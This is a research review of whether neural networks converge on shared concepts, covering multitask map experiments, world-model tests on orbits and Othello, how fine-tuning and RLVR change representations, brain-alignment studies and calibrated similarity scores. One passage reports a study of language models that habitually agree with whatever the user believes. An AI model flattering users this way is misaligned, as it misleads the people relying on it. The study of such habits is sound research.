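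Park then trained networks on two or three tasks and compared only pairs with no task in common, such as a network trained on distance and triangle area and one trained on inside and perimeter. Average CKA rose sharply from one task to two and levelled off near 0.85 in layers four to six. In the third layer it was still rising at three tasks. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different random starting weights scored at least 0.89, so training on entirely different tasks lowered CKA only slightly more than changing the starting weights did. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the directions of greatest spread showed a recognisable map of the world without any probe.

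No network learned the crossing task alone, but networks could learn it when trained on any other task at the same time. Park suggests that the other task leads the network to build coordinates, which it can then use for crossing. These averages exclude crossing because including its failed single-task network would have exaggerated the convergence.

The single-task networks don't seem to have differed because of poor performance or too little training, since they answered accurately and their layouts had settled within about the first 15% of training. But every network trained on 42 million lines in total, and each added task brought a million new distinct lines, so networks with more tasks repeated their data less often. The experiment does not separate the effect of less repetition from the effect of the tasks themselves.

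### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

If the seven-task network uses one map for all its tasks, it should be able to learn about a new city through one task and use it in the other six. Park tested this with Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Park then trained the network further on 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one of these cities, mixed with old questions to prevent forgetting.

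After training on angle questions about the new Atlantis cities, the network improved on questions about those cities in all the other tasks. After training on distance questions, it could use the new cities for distances and almost nothing else. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two networks' internal representations are, partly predicted which tasks' training would improve performance on other tasks. CKA was measured between the original single-task networks, though, while the network in this test had learned all seven tasks together and had a common layout for them.

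Park also tried all 21 pairs of tasks. Pairs that included distance did worse than the better of their two tasks did alone. Training on both should work at least as well, since the tasks' answers never conflict. To see where the model had placed the new cities, Park trained a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to those in Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the further training had included distance.

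Park calls distance a "divergent" task, meaning one whose layout differs from the others' when a network learns it alone. Park's proposed explanation is that training on such a task puts new cities in directions of the space that the other tasks do not use. A network that had the invented cities of Atlantis in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location was not the problem. A network with about four times as many parameters (adjustable weights) had the same difficulty. But Park acknowledges that the evidence is a correlation, and only one of the seven tasks was divergent, so it is hard to tell whether low similarity causes the harm.

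The result matters for shared concepts because a concept that cannot be extended to new instances is limited, and CKA would not have revealed this limit, since it compares only cities that both networks already know.

### Same pictures, different labels

All of Park's networks learned about the same cities. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of sharing data from that of sharing tasks. They trained pairs of networks on the same kind of task and varied the proportion of training examples the two had in common, from none to all. CKA generally rose with this proportion in image classifiers and small language models, but less consistently in an image-generating network.

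Varying only the tasks is harder, because new tasks usually come with new data. Li and colleagues therefore made pictures that each have a shape, a digit and a colour, and changed only the labels. At the lowest level of overlap, one network names the shape and the other names the digit. At the middle level, each names two attributes, one of which they share. At the highest level, both name all three. CKA rose with the overlap, although every pair of networks trained on identical pictures.

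This shows that labels matter even when the data are the same, but it does not show that the effect comes from sharing a task. As the overlap grows, each network also has to distinguish more classes, from 8 or 10 at the lowest level to 80 or 100 at the middle one and 800 at the highest. Park's networks became more alike when they had more tasks, even with none in common, and the same effect could explain part of this result. Comparing two networks that both name only the shape would help separate these explanations.

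Li and colleagues also report the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how well one predicts the other. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared labels on fixed pictures, and 0.747 when data and tasks overlapped together. These numbers are weak evidence that tasks matter more than data, because they come from different datasets and do not measure how much each factor raises similarity.

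On two of the standard photograph collections, however, networks that shared more classes became less similar on test pictures from the same collection. Li and colleagues attribute this to the representations being more spread out. That cannot be the whole explanation, because scaling all the representations up equally does not change CKA.

### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare networks that give the same output for practically every input but differ greatly internally. Each network produces a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and returning that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. Each hidden neuron's activity across all positions also forms a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

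One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A program randomly changed the networks behind the chosen pictures, and after many generations one line produced a skull, which nobody had set as a goal. Kumar and colleagues took a layered version of this network, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent (the usual method of small error-reducing steps) to reproduce the skull. The retrained network's picture looks identical to the original.

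In the bred network, the left and right halves match from the early layers onwards, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy shows hardly any symmetry before the output. Changing one weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the copy, changing single weights smears the picture in ways that correspond to no part of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. They found the same contrast in images of a butterfly and an apple.

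One objection is that neurons are only one choice of axes, and the copy might look orderly after a rotation. Kumar and colleagues replotted its activity along the directions of greatest variation and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disordered, and the bred network still produced sensible variations. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, although they still judged orderliness by eye.

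The skulls are a clear counterexample to inferring similar concepts from similar outputs. They are weaker evidence about whether training produces shared concepts, because the comparison is between a bred network and a trained one, and two trained networks might still resemble each other. Drawing one picture is also a very narrow task, so little convergence is expected under the multitask argument. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether a network that had to draw thousands of skulls would learn to represent their symmetry once and reuse it.

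Researchers see hints of the same problem in language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. It might have had one general procedure for adding, or only enough separate procedures to cover both cases.

Later work suggests that networks trained by gradient descent do not have to be disordered. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull paper, train a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first. The first network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activity easy to compress. A network trained this way drew the butterfly almost exactly as before, but with much more regular neurons.

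Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. Small transformers often memorise the training examples in this task long before they can solve new ones. With the added goal, they reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the steps needed with only the usual penalty on large weights.

Architecture seems to matter too. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), orderly circuits for the Picbreeder images appear only within a narrow range of depth and number of connections. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that the more surplus neurons a network has, the wider the range of similarity scores it can have with a fixed reference network while computing the same function. Constraints that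 favour efficient networks can restore the link between function and geometry. Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle therefore cannot explain convergence by itself.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. The network predicted planets' next positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newtonian mechanics, a simple law determines these orbits from the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had organised what it learned around the same quantities.

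They test a network by training it further on a small amount of data for a new task and examining how it generalises to new cases. A network that already has the relevant concepts should generalise as those concepts imply. Here the new task was to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

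Vafa and colleagues then ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. From its predictions, the program recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information. Another network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also failed. The five formulas show that the first network's predictions did not follow one simple law, but they need not be laws that the network uses, since the program returns some formula for any set of numbers.

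Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn which moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top choice for the next move was then legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained some of these networks further to reproduce the board, the networks made errors, but the incorrect boards often allowed the same next moves as the real ones.

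The transformer showed a similar pattern on small new tasks. Its score for telling different boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The training task requires knowing only which moves are legal, which is less than knowing the whole board. Two such networks could therefore agree closely, but the concept they shared would be coarser than the position on the board.

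The networks had still learned something about the board. After further training to judge which player had more pieces, the transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It had clearly learned much of what this task needs by predicting moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure with orbits came from the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered the positions with an R² of only 0.86, and a network without accurate positions cannot compute an inverse-square force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

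This was not enough for the network to learn Newton's law. Given the last 100 positions, the network encoded the shape of the orbit, which Kepler described as an ellipse. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues allowed only the last two positions, probes recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The network with the longer history made better predictions.

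The reply shows that a transformer can learn to encode force, but it answers only part of the original criticism. A probe shows that information is present in a network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a network uses that information on a new task. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun in their simulations the same gravitational strength, so the force depends only on the planet's position and the simulations do not test whether the network has learned the role of mass.

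The contrast between the two networks may be their most important result for the question of convergence. Both networks had the same task and the same kind of data, but how much of the past they could use determined whether force or the ellipse was easier to read from them.

### From two coordinates to harder worlds

Park's experiment is good evidence that training networks on a greater variety of tasks can make them more alike, even when they have no task in common. But all seven tasks are functions of the same two numbers per city. Once a network has two tasks to learn, building the map may be the easiest way to learn both. It is much less clear that summarising a text and solving a reasoning problem depend on any one small set of quantities.

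Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, tried a world that is harder to compress. Their networks learned properties of permutations, which are orderings of up to 30 numbers. The properties included how often a number is larger than the next one and how many numbers are in their original place, and no two coordinates could capture them all. When each network was trained on one property, CKA between networks averaged 0.14 if their properties were directly related mathematically and 0.09 otherwise. When each was trained on four properties and the two networks being compared shared none, the averages were between 0.27 and 0.36, and they did not rise steadily as more of the properties were related.

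More tasks therefore seem to have helped here too, but the networks remained far below Park's 0.85. Part of the gap may be because every network had only 20,000 training steps, so those with more tasks got less training on each. Probes for properties outside the training set improved from an R² of 0.21 with one task to 0.30 with sixteen, but an untrained network reached 0.215.

In a companion world of whole numbers, the choice of tasks mattered more than their number. Meng and colleagues gave trained networks twenty examples of subtracting one from a number, then tested them on new problems. A network that had learned eight tasks, including adding one to a number, answered 72% correctly. Without that task, it answered only 17% correctly. A network that had learned sixteen tasks, including adding one to a number, answered 21% correctly, and doubling its training raised this to 36%.

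The networks in each of these similarity comparisons also had the same architecture, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to the tasks. This is plausible because a single design choice in the orbit experiments changed which physical quantity a network encoded best. Models from different developers differ in many such choices, so the convergence of Park's networks does not show that those models converge too.

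## What further training on reasoning, summarisation and question answering changes

The networks in Park's experiment started from random weights, so any structure they ended up with had to come from training on their tasks. A language model is usually trained on reasoning, summarisation and question answering after pretraining has given it a semantic space. Even if training on varied tasks makes new networks more alike, training a pretrained model on another task might not make it more like other models. The extra training could build new conceptual structure, or it could teach the model to use its existing structure better.

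Shi's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, describes better ways of adapting models to such tasks as "bringing us closer to achieving artificial general intelligence". Training can raise a model's score whether or not it gives the model shared concepts, so researchers have to compare the model's internals before and after training.

### Reasoning

Developers train models to reason in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce finished solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

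Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, tested whether reasoning training improves a model's semantic space. They paired each model with a version of it that had gone through reasoning training, and turned both into embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text so that software can search or group texts by meaning. They removed the part that predicts tokens, averaged the last layer's vectors over each text, and used contrastive training on 1.6 million examples to put texts with similar meanings close together and others further apart. They converted both models in a pair the same way, so a better starting space should have led to better scores.

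| Models before and after | Training | Multilingual tasks | Code tasks | Searches that need reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, Qwen3-0.6B | Supervised | 53.50 → 41.47 | 55.29 → 56.28 | 13.06 → 13.71 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SimpleRL-Zoo | RLVR | 51.25 → 51.27 | 57.41 → 57.53 | 14.05 → 13.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SimpleRL-Zoo | RLVR | 54.73 → 54.54 | 58.98 → 58.72 | 17.71 → 17.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ProRL | RLVR | 46.19 → 46.25 | 45.47 → 45.87 | 9.02 → 9.47 |
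| Qwen3-4B, PSR | RLVR | 59.85 → 59.79 | 63.90 → 64.57 | 18.10 → 18.17 |

RLVR changed no score by as much as one point. The gains of 0.40 and 0.67 on code and 0.45 on searches that need reasoning are tiny, and the other two RLVR pairs show none as large. But all three gains are more than five times the standard deviation across three training runs, so Chan and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the paired models statistically identical. In the supervised pair, the score fell by 12 points on the multilingual tasks but rose more than in any RLVR pair on the other two benchmarks. With only one such pair, it is hard to tell whether supervised fine-tuning or something peculiar to that model caused the loss.

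To find out what had changed inside, Chan and colleagues compared paired models at three levels:

- Coordinates: whether each neuron still has the same role. They rotated one model's points to fit the other's as closely as possible, then scored how far the rotation matched neurons one to one (close to 1) or blended them together (close to 0).
- Geometry: whether the layout is the same, using CKA for the overall pattern and neighbour overlap for the local one.
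- Function: whether a probe that recognises the topic of a news article in one model also works, unchanged, on the other. This can work without a connecting map because the later model started from the earlier one's weights.

Their main comparison uses three models. Supervised fine-tuning turned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and an unusually long course of RLVR turned that model into ProRL. CKA dropped across the supervised step but stayed high across the RLVR step, where the news probe also transferred better. The table gives the other measurements, which use tokens from worked solutions to hard maths problems.

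| | Supervised step | Same pair after contrastive training | RLVR step | Same pair after contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one match of neurons | 0.108 | 0.142 | 0.161 | 0.863 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 5 | 0.052 | 0.069 | 0.455 | 0.451 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 50 | 0.132 | 0.091 | 0.577 | 0.531 |

Neighbour overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. With k = 5, a score of 0.455 means that about three of a token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same, and 0.052 means that on average fewer than one did. So RLVR kept the overall layout but reorganised local neighbourhoods. However, the tokens came from maths solutions, so these results may be weak evidence about whether "dog" is still next to "wolf". Chan and colleagues suggest that RLVR moves related reasoning steps closer together.

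Contrastive training realigned the RLVR pair's coordinates and overall geometry, mostly within the first 200 of 782 steps. It did not restore the neighbourhoods, so Chan and colleagues call the change in neighbourhoods irreversible, although they tried only one kind of later training.

Their account of the coordinates doesn't entirely fit their numbers. They describe the neurons of the RLVR pair as matching almost one to one even before contrastive training, but that pair scored 0.161, barely above the supervised pair. The same pair scored 0.83 on general exam questions, so the disruption seems to be mostly in text like the maths it trained on. Contrastive training also lowered the Qwen3-4B pair's score on the maths solutions from 0.81 to 0.59, so it did not bring every pair closer.

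Chan and colleagues conclude that RLVR teaches a model to make better use of its existing semantic structure and leaves that structure largely unchanged. Drawing on earlier work including *RL's Razor*, they suggest this is likely because the model learns from its own attempts, which are already fairly probable under its old weights, so small adjustments are enough. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes the model towards text it might never have written.

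But the conclusion covers only RLVR. Over the three models' full training, the supervised step of reasoning training did change the layout a great deal. All the models in the study are also small, with at most seven billion parameters, and descend from Alibaba's Qwen models.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, found a similar contrast in two bad habits of language models: repeating text in a loop and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each habit, they identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicts it and the main directions in which these neurons vary together. Supervised fine-tuning moved those directions considerably. Training with rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often the model entered the associated states, or how strongly those states affected its output. This supports Chan and colleagues' account of the two methods,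 although a habit of agreeing with the user is not a concept in the sense that matters here.

### Summarisation

The best-known before-and-after experiment on summarisation compares language models with human brains. In *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, Aw and Toneva (2022) tested four language models and versions of them further trained on BookSum, a collection of book chapters with human-written summaries. The chapters average more than 5,000 words, so a summary has to connect events that are far apart.

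The brain data came from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in a scanner, one word every half second. Aw and Toneva gave the same chapter to the models and fitted a linear map from each model's representations to the readers' brain activity. They tested each map on a held-out part of the chapter by using its predictions to identify which of two 40-second stretches a set of scans came from, where guessing would be right half the time.

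All four models did better after training on BookSum, but only when given at least 20 words of context. The improvement was larger for passages about characters than for those about emotions or movements. Three of the four had not become better at predicting the chapter's missing words, so word prediction could not explain their gains. Aw and Toneva concluded that the models had developed a deeper understanding of language.

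Two of their control experiments make this less certain. In the first, a model trained to summarise news articles, which are much shorter, matched brain activity no better than the original, so learning to summarise was not enough by itself. In the second, they trained the original models to predict words in the BookSum text, without summarising it. For two of the four models, this improved the match with the brain as much as learning to summarise had. Aw and Toneva reply that this control is hard to interpret because it also made the models better at predicting the *Harry Potter* text, which can itself improve the match. Still, for those two models, the extra training on novels may be what helped.

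When Aw and Toneva used one reader's brain activity to predict another's, they were right about 61% of the time. The best layers of the BookSum models reached about 60%. The scores in this experiment therefore fall between 50% and 61%, and a model can predict a reader's brain activity as well as another person's brain activity does while still missing most of what either person understood.

Even a clear gain in predicting brain activity would not show that the four models had become more alike. Suppose that brain activity depends on who is present in a scene and where it takes place. If training teaches one model to track the people and another to track the places, both will predict brain activity better despite having learned different things. Prediction scores would not reveal the difference, because the linear map can use whatever is predictive in each model and ignore the rest. Aw and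 Toneva found the gains in the early and middle layers of two models, only in the last layers of another, and in nearly all layers of the fourth.

### Question answering and instructions

Developers now rarely train a general language model on question answering alone. Instead, they use instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning the model on many kinds of requests paired with suitable responses, including large numbers of questions and answers.

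Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, extended the brain comparison to 25 models, 17 of them instruction-tuned, and to two more sets of brain recordings. Instruction tuning improved the match with brain activity by 6.2% on average, which is small in absolute terms. The correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.220 to 0.229 in a 13-billion-parameter model and from 0.227 to 0.232 in a 33-billion-parameter model. Some of the larger models hardly improved.

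To separate the effect of instructions from that of extra text, Aw, Montariol and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same examples, one with the instructions and one without. The match with human brain activity improved in both copies, but more in the one trained with instructions. Across all models, the match correlated at 0.81 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, but at only 0.19 with scores on algorithmic reasoning problems. Most of the models did poorly on the reasoning problems, however, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Instruction tuning had no general effect on how well the models predicted people's reading times, and half of them showed no change or became worse.

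A later study found that instruction tuning did not improve the match with brain activity either. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 50 people who read science articles in a scanner. Larger models matched both brain activity and eye movements better, but instruction-tuned models did no better than base models (models with pretraining only) of the same size. The result was the same for a Chinese audiobook, with newer models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

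The two studies measured different things, so this is not a direct replication. Aw, Montariol and colleagues used the models' representations, whereas Gao and colleagues used attention weights, which set how much each word draws on each earlier word. Instruction tuning could change a model's representations without changing its attention weights. Gao and colleagues' most informative result may be that putting a request such as "Please paraphrase this sentence" before a sentence significantly shifted the attention weights within the sentence in the tuned models but not in the base models. Random words had no such effect. This suggests that the tuned models had learned when to process a sentence differently, which is closer to using existing structure than to building new structure.

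Comparisons within models support the same view. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) measured how similar the parts of a model that handle subject-verb agreement are across languages. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from five developers and found that tuning changed this similarity only modestly and in no consistent direction.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that when an instruction-tuned model read text it had not written, its representations kept nearly the same shape as the base model's and mostly pointed in similar directions. When the model produced its own text, its representations again kept their shape but rotated to new directions. Chan and colleagues could have missed this rotation because they compared their models on solutions written by another model, Qwen3-32B. Their geometric findings would still hold, since a rotation affects neither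 of their measures.

### Training on groups of synonyms

If training on tasks does little to improve a model's concepts, one can also try the reverse and train on concepts to see whether the tasks improve. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, did this by changing what counts as a correct prediction. In ordinary training, if a text reads "this sticker can be placed here", then "placed" is right and "attached" is wrong, although both would make sense. They instead reward the model for the total probability it gives to a set T* of words that fit the same place:

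L = −log Σ p(t | text so far), summed over all words t in T*.

Suppose the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2 and "attached" and "put" 0.15 each. The ordinary error is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The new error uses the sum of the three probabilities, so it is −log 0.5, or about 0.7, and the model can reduce it by raising the probability of any of the three words.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to nouns, verbs and adjectives in nine base models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with one to eight billion parameters. After training, the models' similarity scores for pairs of sentences agreed better with human ratings, and their vectors worked better on 14 of 15 tasks such as classification and clustering. Accuracy rose on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, mostly school science questions, but not on three tests of common sense, which involve tasks such as choosing the likely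 continuation of an everyday scene. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grouping words by meaning helps a model retrieve facts, whereas common sense depends on expectations about situations that synonyms do not capture.

The controls are good. Training with synonym groups led to better results on the similarity ratings and the knowledge questions than ordinary training on the same text, training with random word groups, or training on extra copies of the text with synonyms swapped in. So better-organised word meanings do seem to help with some questions, but the effect is selective, which counts against the idea that reasoning tests measure one general conceptual ability.

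The details of the method suggest that the training mostly made the models rely more on concepts they already had. Zhang and colleagues drew the synonyms from the models themselves. They took each model's 100 most likely words for a given place and either kept those whose vectors were close to the original word's or asked the instruction-tuned version of the same model to choose. Very little training was enough. Applying the new objective to a single word per text improved agreement with human ratings about as much as applying it to every noun, verb and adjective, and a quarter of the texts worked nearly as well as all 8,000. A model could hardly learn a new system of concepts from so little training.

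Models that change more internally during training can perform worse. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained a Llama model on text with some words replaced by more general ones. The versions that differed most from the original, as measured by CKA, tended to predict new text worse.

Zhang and colleagues also gave their models a short course of contrastive training. Before it, versions of the same model, including some they had deliberately damaged with random word groups, differed by up to 30 points on the embedding tests. Afterwards, they differed by less than two points. Contrastive training can therefore hide large differences between starting points, so the nearly equal benchmark scores of Chan and colleagues' RLVR pairs are weak evidence that RLVR had changed little. Chan and colleagues' direct measurements of geometry are much better evidence. Contrastive training does not erase every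 difference, however, since their supervised pair had a 12-point gap.

On the whole, these experiments suggest that training on the three tasks mostly uses concepts the model learned in pretraining. The evidence is strongest for RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning can rearrange a model's representation space, but none of the experiments shows that the new arrangement contains more general concepts than the old one.

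### Models from different makers

All these experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, with a brain or with human ratings. To test whether training gives different models shared concepts, researchers would instead have to measure how similar base models from several developers are, train them all on the same task, and measure again. They would also need a control group of models trained for the same amount on unrelated text. No published study seems to do this for reasoning, summarisation or question answering.

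Comparing only finished models can't show what tuning changed. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports moderate to high representational similarity (CKA) between most pairs of instruction-tuned models, despite differences in architecture, pretraining data and tuning. The paper suggests that tuning shifts each model's geometry but preserves a common semantic core. That is plausible, but the similarity could have been higher or lower before tuning. Tuning can also make models' wording more alike, which doesn't show that their concepts are more alike.

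Two models could each change very little in training and still become much more alike, as measured by CKA, if they changed in the right directions. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two models' centred similarity tables, treated as long vectors, and such angles obey the triangle inequality. Suppose two base models have a CKA of 0.6, an angle of about 53°, and each has a CKA of 0.98 with its base version after training, an angle of about 11.5°. The angle between the trained models can then differ from 53° by up to 23°, so the inequality permits any CKA from 0.24 to 0.86.

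## Similarity scores across large pretrained models

Comparing finished models can show how alike they are, but not which part of their training made them alike. Most of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from such comparisons. Researchers often use the same models and test pictures but disagree about what the results mean. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure similarity.

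### A thousand pictures with captions

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models of different sizes, and the pictures' captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). They measured neighbour overlap with k = 10, comparing each picture's nearest pictures in a vision model with its caption's nearest captions in a language model. Nobody knew in advance which layers should correspond, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

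Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the overlap was also larger for better vision models. The top score of 0.16 means that on average only 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, though random pairing of captions and pictures would give about 0.1 of a neighbour.

Huh and colleagues also compared the representations of 78 vision models. Models that did well on more of the 19 image classification tasks in the test had representations more similar to one another. This fits the multitask argument, but many of the models had learned from artificial images, so the weaker models may also have differed more in their training data.

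Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap partly because centred kernel alignment (CKA) showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable if the aim is to find any common structure. But in their idealised world, two models agree on every distance, including those between unrelated things, so their evidence supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

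### Why larger models can score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić gave two reasons why similarity scores can rise with model size even if larger models have no more in common than smaller ones.

One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. Suppose two models each assign random vectors to the same four animals. In two dimensions, the distances between the animals vary a lot and usually differ between the models. In ten thousand dimensions, random vectors are almost equally long and almost at right angles to one another, so in both models every animal is about equally far from every other. The two tables of similarities are then nearly the same and CKA is close to 1, although neither model contains any information about animals.

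For random vectors of this kind, with n items and d dimensions in each model, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, it is about 0.2 for 256 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. By contrast, the chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for any number of dimensions, because the overlap depends only on which items are closest.

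The other reason is depth. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 pairs of layers, while comparing two 40-layer models gives 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144, so keeping only the best pair tends to give deeper models higher scores.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a calibration procedure that works for any similarity score:

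1. Compute the score s in the usual way, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute the score again, including the choice of the best layers. Any similarity that remains is due to chance.
4. Repeat the last two steps, for example 500 times. Sort the 500 chance scores together with the real one, and take the 476th smallest of the 501 as the threshold τ. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
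5. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below the threshold. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45, and two larger models have a score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60. The calibrated scores are 0.27 and 0.25, so the larger models no longer look more similar to each other than the small ones do.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the 1,024 captioned pictures, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language models' ranking by capability. A high value means more capable language models are more similar to the vision models.

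| Similarity score | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (a version with a built-in correction for chance) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how well one space fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The scores that compare whole layouts lost much of their trend, while neighbour overlap kept nearly all of it. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are near each other. They found the same contrast when they compared language models with models trained on video.

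Calibration removed much of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs were still significantly above chance on both kinds of score. For linear CKA, it is fair to say that the growth "largely disappears", since the correlation of 0.45 means some of it remains.

Even between close neighbours, distances did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs and is sensitive to exactly how close they are. Its raw scores were near 1, but after calibration the scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance.

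### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether ten neighbours out of 1,024 should count as local. If only one other picture in a small collection shows a car, both models will choose it as the nearest neighbour of a car. In a larger collection, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are sensible.

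To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as starting points and searched for their neighbours in collections of one million and then 15 million captioned pictures. They used the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. Most of the matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that the team's filter had missed.

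The score could have fallen simply because the task became harder. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would produce among 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance is not enough to show convergence, because two identical representations would agree however many items there were. Their controls support them, because the score did not collapse for every pair. Two vision models, or two language models, kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

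When they always took the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, however large the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. But 1% of 15 million items is 150,000, which is closer to a broad category than to a neighbourhood. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local similarity in those results was coarse too, and that the local and global scores measured much the same overlap in two ways.

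The link with model strength also depended on scale. Among a million items, better language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with the vision model, but did share more of their nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original test to 55 language models. They fitted a line to the older models' scores and checked whether it predicted the newer models' scores. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were worse than using the newer models' average for every newer model. On two measures closer to text prediction, the old trend partly continued.

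This is good evidence that better reasoning scores no longer bring language models closer to these vision models. It is weaker evidence that convergence has stopped. Similarity levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2 tested, but the newer language models were not compared with newer, stronger vision models.

A simpler explanation for the low scores may be that captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed captions increase the overlap. Koepke and colleagues therefore used an AI model to write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by type of object. Longer descriptions raised the scores at first, but the gain levelled off between 100 and 250 words.

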